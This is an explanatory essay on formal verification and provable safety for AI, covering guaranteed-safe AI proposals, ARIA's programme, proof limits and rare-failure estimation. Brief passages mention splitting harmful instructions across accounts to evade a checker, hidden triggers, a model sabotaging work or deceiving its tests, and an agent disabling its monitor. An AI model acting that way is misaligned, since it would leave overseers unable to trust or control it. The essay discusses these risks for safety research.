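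Ma and colleagues measured how much the specification matters on 500 real software issues. About a quarter of the repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test still had counterexamples. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent. Asking it to write its own specifications did not help, and only 56 per cent of them passed an audit. Most of the others described only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues also report that the audit rejected 51 per cent of specifications for solved issues and 92 per cent for unsolved ones. These rates must cover a different set of specifications from the 56 per cent figure, because otherwise the overall rejection rate would be above 51 per cent, not 44.

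Sosso and colleagues report far more optimistic results, with systems writing valid specifications for up to 98.8 per cent of tasks. But each task was a single function with a short description, and the systems judged the validity of their own specifications, although the researchers inspected the results. Ma and colleagues used vague reports about large programs, which is closer to ordinary software work.

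Showing the model existing code can make its specification worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and a faulty program. The models wrote a well-formed specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. When a verifier accepted a faulty program, it was usually because the model had copied the fault into the specification.

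### Errors outside the proof

The proof checker can also be wrong. Lean limits this risk by relying on a small core program, the kernel, and its website lists several independent versions of the kernel (Lean, 2026). But in September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear valid in all stable Lean versions up to 4.33.1. A later version fixes the bug.

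Lean's website also describes an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. The system proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, provided the file is within a size limit. A program that never compresses anything would also satisfy this guarantee, so the converted library also had to pass ordinary tests.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib on unusual inputs. After 105 million runs, the tests had found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is good evidence that the verification worked. But they did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover. Every compiled Lean program needs this runtime.

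The proofs by Ma and colleagues have a similar limit. They apply to a translation of the repaired code, and they assume that the translation is accurate and that the functions the code calls behave as described. Ma and colleagues test both assumptions extensively, with at least 100,000 inputs for the translation, but do not prove them.

### A property of several outputs together

Projection, run-time checks and proofs of correctness are most useful when a formal rule can determine whether each output is acceptable, as with a speed limit, a timetable or a program with a formal specification. A shield can also cover a sequence of actions, but only if its model records all relevant earlier events.

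Suppose a chatbot must never give anyone complete instructions for making a weapon. For simplicity, suppose also that experts have listed the ten necessary steps, so a program can recognise each one. A user can request each step from a different account, so that each reply contains only one step, which may also appear in an ordinary chemistry textbook. A checker that blocks only complete instructions would approve all ten replies. Blocking every individual step would prevent this, but it would also block harmless questions from students. A checker given only one reply, or even one whole conversation, cannot detect the violation, because it depends on the combination of replies across accounts.

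## What the hardness means for provable safety

Harm can depend on many replies together and on what people do with them, so several research programmes want to prove the safety of a larger system that includes the machines and people around the network. Most of the proofs they propose are not about neural networks, so the hardness of verifying networks does not necessarily make these programmes impossible.

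### What each programme would prove

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. The hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid. Machines that act in the world would follow the same rule. For example, terrorists might use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory synthesise its DNA and spread it with drones. The design program, the chips it runs on, the synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan would fail if any one of these checks worked.

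They expect that the powerful programs people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, because language models' inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. An AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a wider family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier, in a broader sense than before, produces a proof or a numerical bound showing how well the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The specifications in earlier sections related inputs to outputs, but a world model lets φ refer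 to outcomes. For the question about a medicine, the world model could include the possibility that the person asking has an allergy.

The guarantee can apply to the AI system or only to its output, and the network can remain a black box. For example, a language model might translate a program from C to Rust. The verifier would prove that the two programs behave the same way, without proving anything about the language model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 8 allows a search that covers only some of the possible cases, provided it can bound how much remains.

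The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds an attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is now its technical adviser. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that let it act only within verified limits.

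The programme has changed considerably since then. Its leaders dropped a planned competition to develop specialised machine learning because they expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities (ARIA, 2025). In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for modelling and proof instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work to contain AI agents and protect code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

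| Programme | What the proofs are about | Role of neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Code, hardware and individual actions | Discover algorithms and proofs, but generally do not run in the final system |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | An AI system or its output, relative to a world model | Can remain black boxes if the proof covers their output |
| ARIA since 2026 | Mainly software and hardware that AI helps to verify | Write code and proofs, and may act as controllers |

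ARIA did not give the hardness of verification as its reason for these changes, but Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that directly proving a network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. Ammann proposes training a second network to supply a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function (described earlier), which is much easier to check than to find. Checking the certificate still requires some verification, but of a simpler claim.

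### Models of the physical world

When the proof is no longer about the network itself, the safety guarantee depends more on the world model. Critics object that proofs about symbols do not by themselves rule out harm in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain faults in the program, but not a defective transistor or an accident during the descent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. On that estimate, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

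The objection is stronger for biology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a minimal cell of about two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Simulating a body would also require data on its initial state. When scientists at Google and their collaborators mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Such methods are far from able to prove from physics that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people.

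Dalrymple and colleagues consider current physics accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate. But they acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical laws would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because this also depends on facts about human cells. One of their proposals avoids the problem by narrowing the specification. A DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. The proof would mostly concern the machine's software, so no one would have to simulate a body. It would not cover a new pathogen, or one that somebody assembles from harmless-looking pieces made on several machines.

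The same difficulty arises in ordinary software. A programmer may be able to prove that a program keeps its own data safe. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach. Banning all outside contact would solve this, but would make many programs useless.

World models can include uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

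> (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is 99.9 per cent for one step but only about 37 per cent for 1,000 steps. A guarantee of 99 per cent over 1,000 steps needs an ε of about 0.00001. The value of ε cannot come from the proof and has to come from experience with the model. An adversary may also look for the situations where the model is wrong.

A model can also allow for anything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose a household robot takes two seconds to stop, and the model lets people move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. To be sure of stopping before anyone reaches it, the robot must start braking whenever someone comes within 6 metres, and earlier if it is moving towards them. The guarantee is sound, but the robot would rarely move in an ordinary home. Narrower assumptions about how people move would let the robot do more, but the guarantee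 would not cover anyone who broke them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because the AI's model only has to be accurate for one successful plan, whereas a guarantee must cover every plan that could cause harm. They also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit helps reviewers find errors, but they may still be false.

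Some researchers hope that AI systems will learn suitable models themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model through experience and build a simpler symbolic version of it to use in proofs. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error of such simplified models, but the combined system is still a proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more basic doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that any general AI simple enough to prove safe in advance would need an infeasible amount of computation.

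Proofs of safety for real-world systems also have little precedent. No drone or DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it cannot cause harm, although such a proof would be valuable even without advanced AI. Defenders of provable safety answer that proofs took too much work when people had to write them by hand, and that AI is changing this. The rapid progress on Lean tasks described earlier supports their answer, but those tasks involve finding proofs for a given specification, so the progress is weaker evidence that AI will soon produce accurate models of people, cells or economies.

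### A trilemma and its missing verifier

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues for a more fundamental limit, that no procedure for certifying alignment can be at once sound, complete (here, certifying every aligned system) and tractable (taking polynomial time in the number of parameters). Alignment here means meeting a formal standard of good behaviour over the whole input domain.

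One of the paper's two theorems relies on the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks described earlier, and on undecidability for systems that can simulate any computer. The paper acknowledges that real language models, with limited context and precision, fall outside the undecidability result. It also claims NP-hardness for any non-trivial property, which is too broad. Whether a network's output is positive when all its inputs are zero is a non-trivial property, but it can be checked by running the network once. The theorem is correct for specifications rich enough to express the earlier hardness proofs, and this is enough for the trilemma, provided P ≠ NP and the procedure has to handle every ReLU network.

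The other theorem is meant to hold even if P = NP. According to its proof, a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and for any such list of inputs, there are an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same outputs on the whole list. The verifier must therefore give both systems the same verdict, which means either certifying the misaligned one or rejecting the aligned one.

This argument fails if the verifier can do more than run the system and look at its outputs. Under the paper's definition, a verifier receives the system itself, which for a trained network includes its parameters. Interval bounds, for example, use the weights to prove limits on a network's outputs for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. If P = NP, a verifier that reads the weights could decide every instance of the standard verification problem in polynomial time, so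 the theorem cannot hold for such verifiers.

In the paper's own example, a system with one parameter θ between 0 and 1 outputs 1 if its input x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal points out that systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between these values, so testing other inputs cannot distinguish them. But a verifier that reads θ only has to compare it with 0.05. This check is sound and complete, and it takes one step.

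Even a verifier that cannot read θ does almost as well, because it is given the standard and can test x = 0.05. The output there is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so this single test gives the right verdict for every system except the one with θ = 0.05. The paper derives a larger gap by choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has fixed its tests, whereas a real verifier would be given the boundary before choosing them.

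The paper also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLUs. The specification required an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds proved this for a smaller square covering 49 per cent of the region, but were inconclusive for squares covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal presents this as the gap the theorem predicts. But by the formula given earlier, this network has at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 linear regions. A complete verifier could check them all almost immediately, so the experiment shows only that interval bounds are loose. The network was also wrong on 5 per cent of the points in a test grid. If any of these errors lay in the square region, the specification was false there and no sound verifier could have certified it.

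Only the familiar worst-case result and the limits of testing still hold. Both matter to anyone who audits a model without access to its weights or who wants one tool for all networks. They matter less to a developer who builds a particular system and can inspect all of it.

### One system and one proof

The strongest reply to the hardness results on verification is that a developer needs only one capable system and one proof about it, and can choose a system that is easy to analyse. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, but anyone can see that a program which counts down from 100 to zero does. Similarly, the theorems don't rule out a highly capable system with a short safety proof, though they give no reason to believe that one exists.

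Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a suitable proof must exist for every safe system. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every interpretation that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that a safety property without a proof can be violated. But the proof may be just an exponentially long list of all the cases. Longer proofs take longer to check, so a proof of that length would be useless.

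Most theorists believe that NP differs from coNP. If it does, then whatever rules of proof one adopts, even the shortest safety proofs for some safe networks grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size. The developer therefore has to find a capable system whose structure keeps the proof short.

A proof is much easier to find when it splits into parts that can be found separately. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a proof with two halves. If each half takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find, finding them separately takes 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ attempts, whereas searching for the whole proof at once takes 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of about a trillion. Programmers usually provide such divisions by writing small functions with clear purposes, but training does not favour networks that have them.

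The best evidence that useful systems can have proofs comes from conventional software. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a proof that its code meets its specification. Ammann cites a US military research programme, HACMS, in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying about 8,700 lines of seL4's code had taken around 20 person-years. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, which ARIA hopes AI will change.

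There is much less evidence that systems that learn can be proved safe. Verifiers can handle small aircraft controllers, but training image classifiers to be verifiable still makes them much less accurate when the proof has to cover larger changes to the image. Nobody has produced a verified program that can do what a modern language model does.

Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect verified replacements to perform worse than networks. They argue that the strength of neural networks is in learning, because gradients guide the search for good parameters, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. This is trivially true, because a network is already a program that multiplies and adds numbers, but copying its billions of weights into another programming language would not make it easier to verify. The replacement needs a simpler structure,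 and for much of what a language model has learned, no one has shown that such a structure exists. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program by hand.

They hope that AI tools will extract the structure from trained networks, but they recognise that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. They suggest having a separate AI study the network from outside instead.

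ARIA's present approach depends less on this hope. It uses AI to write software with checkable proofs, so the language model can stay as capable and opaque as before. Ammann still lists the model's reliability as an open concern, because how much AI can help people depends on how well aligned it is. ARIA (2026) claims only that proofs can eliminate whole classes of software attack, which would let defenders concentrate on the rest. This is valuable, but it does not ensure that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice.

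### Short proofs from understanding a network

Finding the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, may make a short proof about the network possible. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, and tried to prove lower limits on their accuracy.

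There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but this becomes impractical for longer lists. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is to give most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof can check this for small groups of numbers instead of whole lists, and there are only 64³, or about 262,000, groups of three.

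To avoid checking every list, the proof assumes the worst about each part of the calculation separately, even if these worst cases never occur together. This makes its limit on accuracy looser, as it did for interval bounds. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker limits, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism led to tighter ones. Researchers can therefore use the length and tightness of a proof to test whether they have understood a network.

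Later work extended the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on an operation from abstract algebra. Their proof took 30 per cent of the time needed to check every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. In another 2024 study, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained how the ReLUs in a network for modular addition (as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2) approximate an integral. They aimed to compute a useful bound in time proportional to the number of parameters.

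These tasks have exact mathematical descriptions and few enough inputs that researchers can check them all and see how good the bounds are. Most of the proofs also guarantee only an average accuracy, so they allow some failures. A universal guarantee for a language model would have to rule out every failure, on a task that has no exact mathematical description and too many inputs to check.

Gross and colleagues identified small, apparently patternless errors in the weights as a major obstacle to proof. Suppose 100 such errors can each change an output by up to 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total change of 10, in case they all push the output in the same direction. If each error raises or lowers the output by 0.1 at random, independently of the others, the total change is typically about 1. The mechanism may work well in practice even though the proof fails, because the proof cannot rule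 out the unlikely case.

### Estimating rare failures without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in California, investigates whether a method can use a network's structure without producing a proof. In the example above, such a method could assume that the 100 errors are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The result is an estimate, which can be wrong but need not be as pessimistic as a proven bound.

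The goal is to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried this on transformers with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs from a known distribution and estimated how often each network would choose particular words whose probabilities were between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each network on more than four billion inputs, while the methods being tested could use only about 65,000.

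Importance sampling methods deliberately generate inputs that are likely to cause the failure, then correct for how much more often those inputs appear. Suppose a network receives 20 random bits and fails only when all of them are 1, which happens about once in a million inputs. If the tester sets each bit to 1 with a probability of 90 per cent, the failing input appears about 12 per cent of the time, which is about 127,000 times as often as it normally would. Dividing 12 per cent by 127,000 recovers the true rate of about one in a million, and a few hundred inputs are enough for a reasonable estimate.

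The other group of methods fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to extreme values. For instance, if a score follows a normal distribution and failure requires a value at least five standard deviations above average, the estimated probability of failure is about 3 in 10 million. The sample doesn't have to contain a failure, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

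Both groups did better than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling has to find the kind of input that causes the failure. If the 20-bit network also failed when all the bits were 0, the tester's skewed inputs would almost never include that case, and the estimate would be half the true value. Importance sampling could miss a deliberately hidden trigger in the same way. Extending a distribution avoids this search in principle, which is why ARC is interested in it despite its weaker results so far.

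Progress on the underlying problem is slow. In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as a challenge for researchers. The largest network ARC considered more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Good estimates do not always require full understanding, but this gives an idea of how far researchers are from understanding a model with billions of parameters.

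Jones and colleagues make their forecasts by extrapolating from the riskiest test queries, while ARC's methods are meant to use the network's internal workings. Both approaches still assume a distribution of inputs, so neither covers someone who searches for an input that makes the network misbehave.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine proofs, estimates, tests, and limits on how people may use the system. In a February 2026 report, for example, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work. The argument relied on tests of the model's behaviour and on the judgement that the model was not skilled enough at deception to invalidate them, and it included no proof about the network.

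Dalrymple and colleagues accept that evidence from tests can contribute to a safety case, but they want the result to include a quantified guarantee. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but engineers lowered the failure rate without proving that any bridge would survive every possible event.

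Combining several safeguards can give a very low estimated failure rate, but the estimate depends on assumptions that need to be justified. If two monitors each miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, only 0.01 per cent of dangerous requests get past both. If the monitors are similar networks that overlook the same requests, the figure remains 1 per cent. An attacker who finds one of those requests can use it repeatedly.

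Formal proofs can strengthen particular steps in such an argument. A proof might show that the software around an AI agent never gives it access to a password, or that the agent cannot switch off its monitor through the operating system. The developer would then no longer need to assume that the agent will not try. To trust the result, a regulator would also need evidence that the proof describes the software actually running. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems. Deciding whether the agent's permitted actions are harmless would still require tests and judgement.
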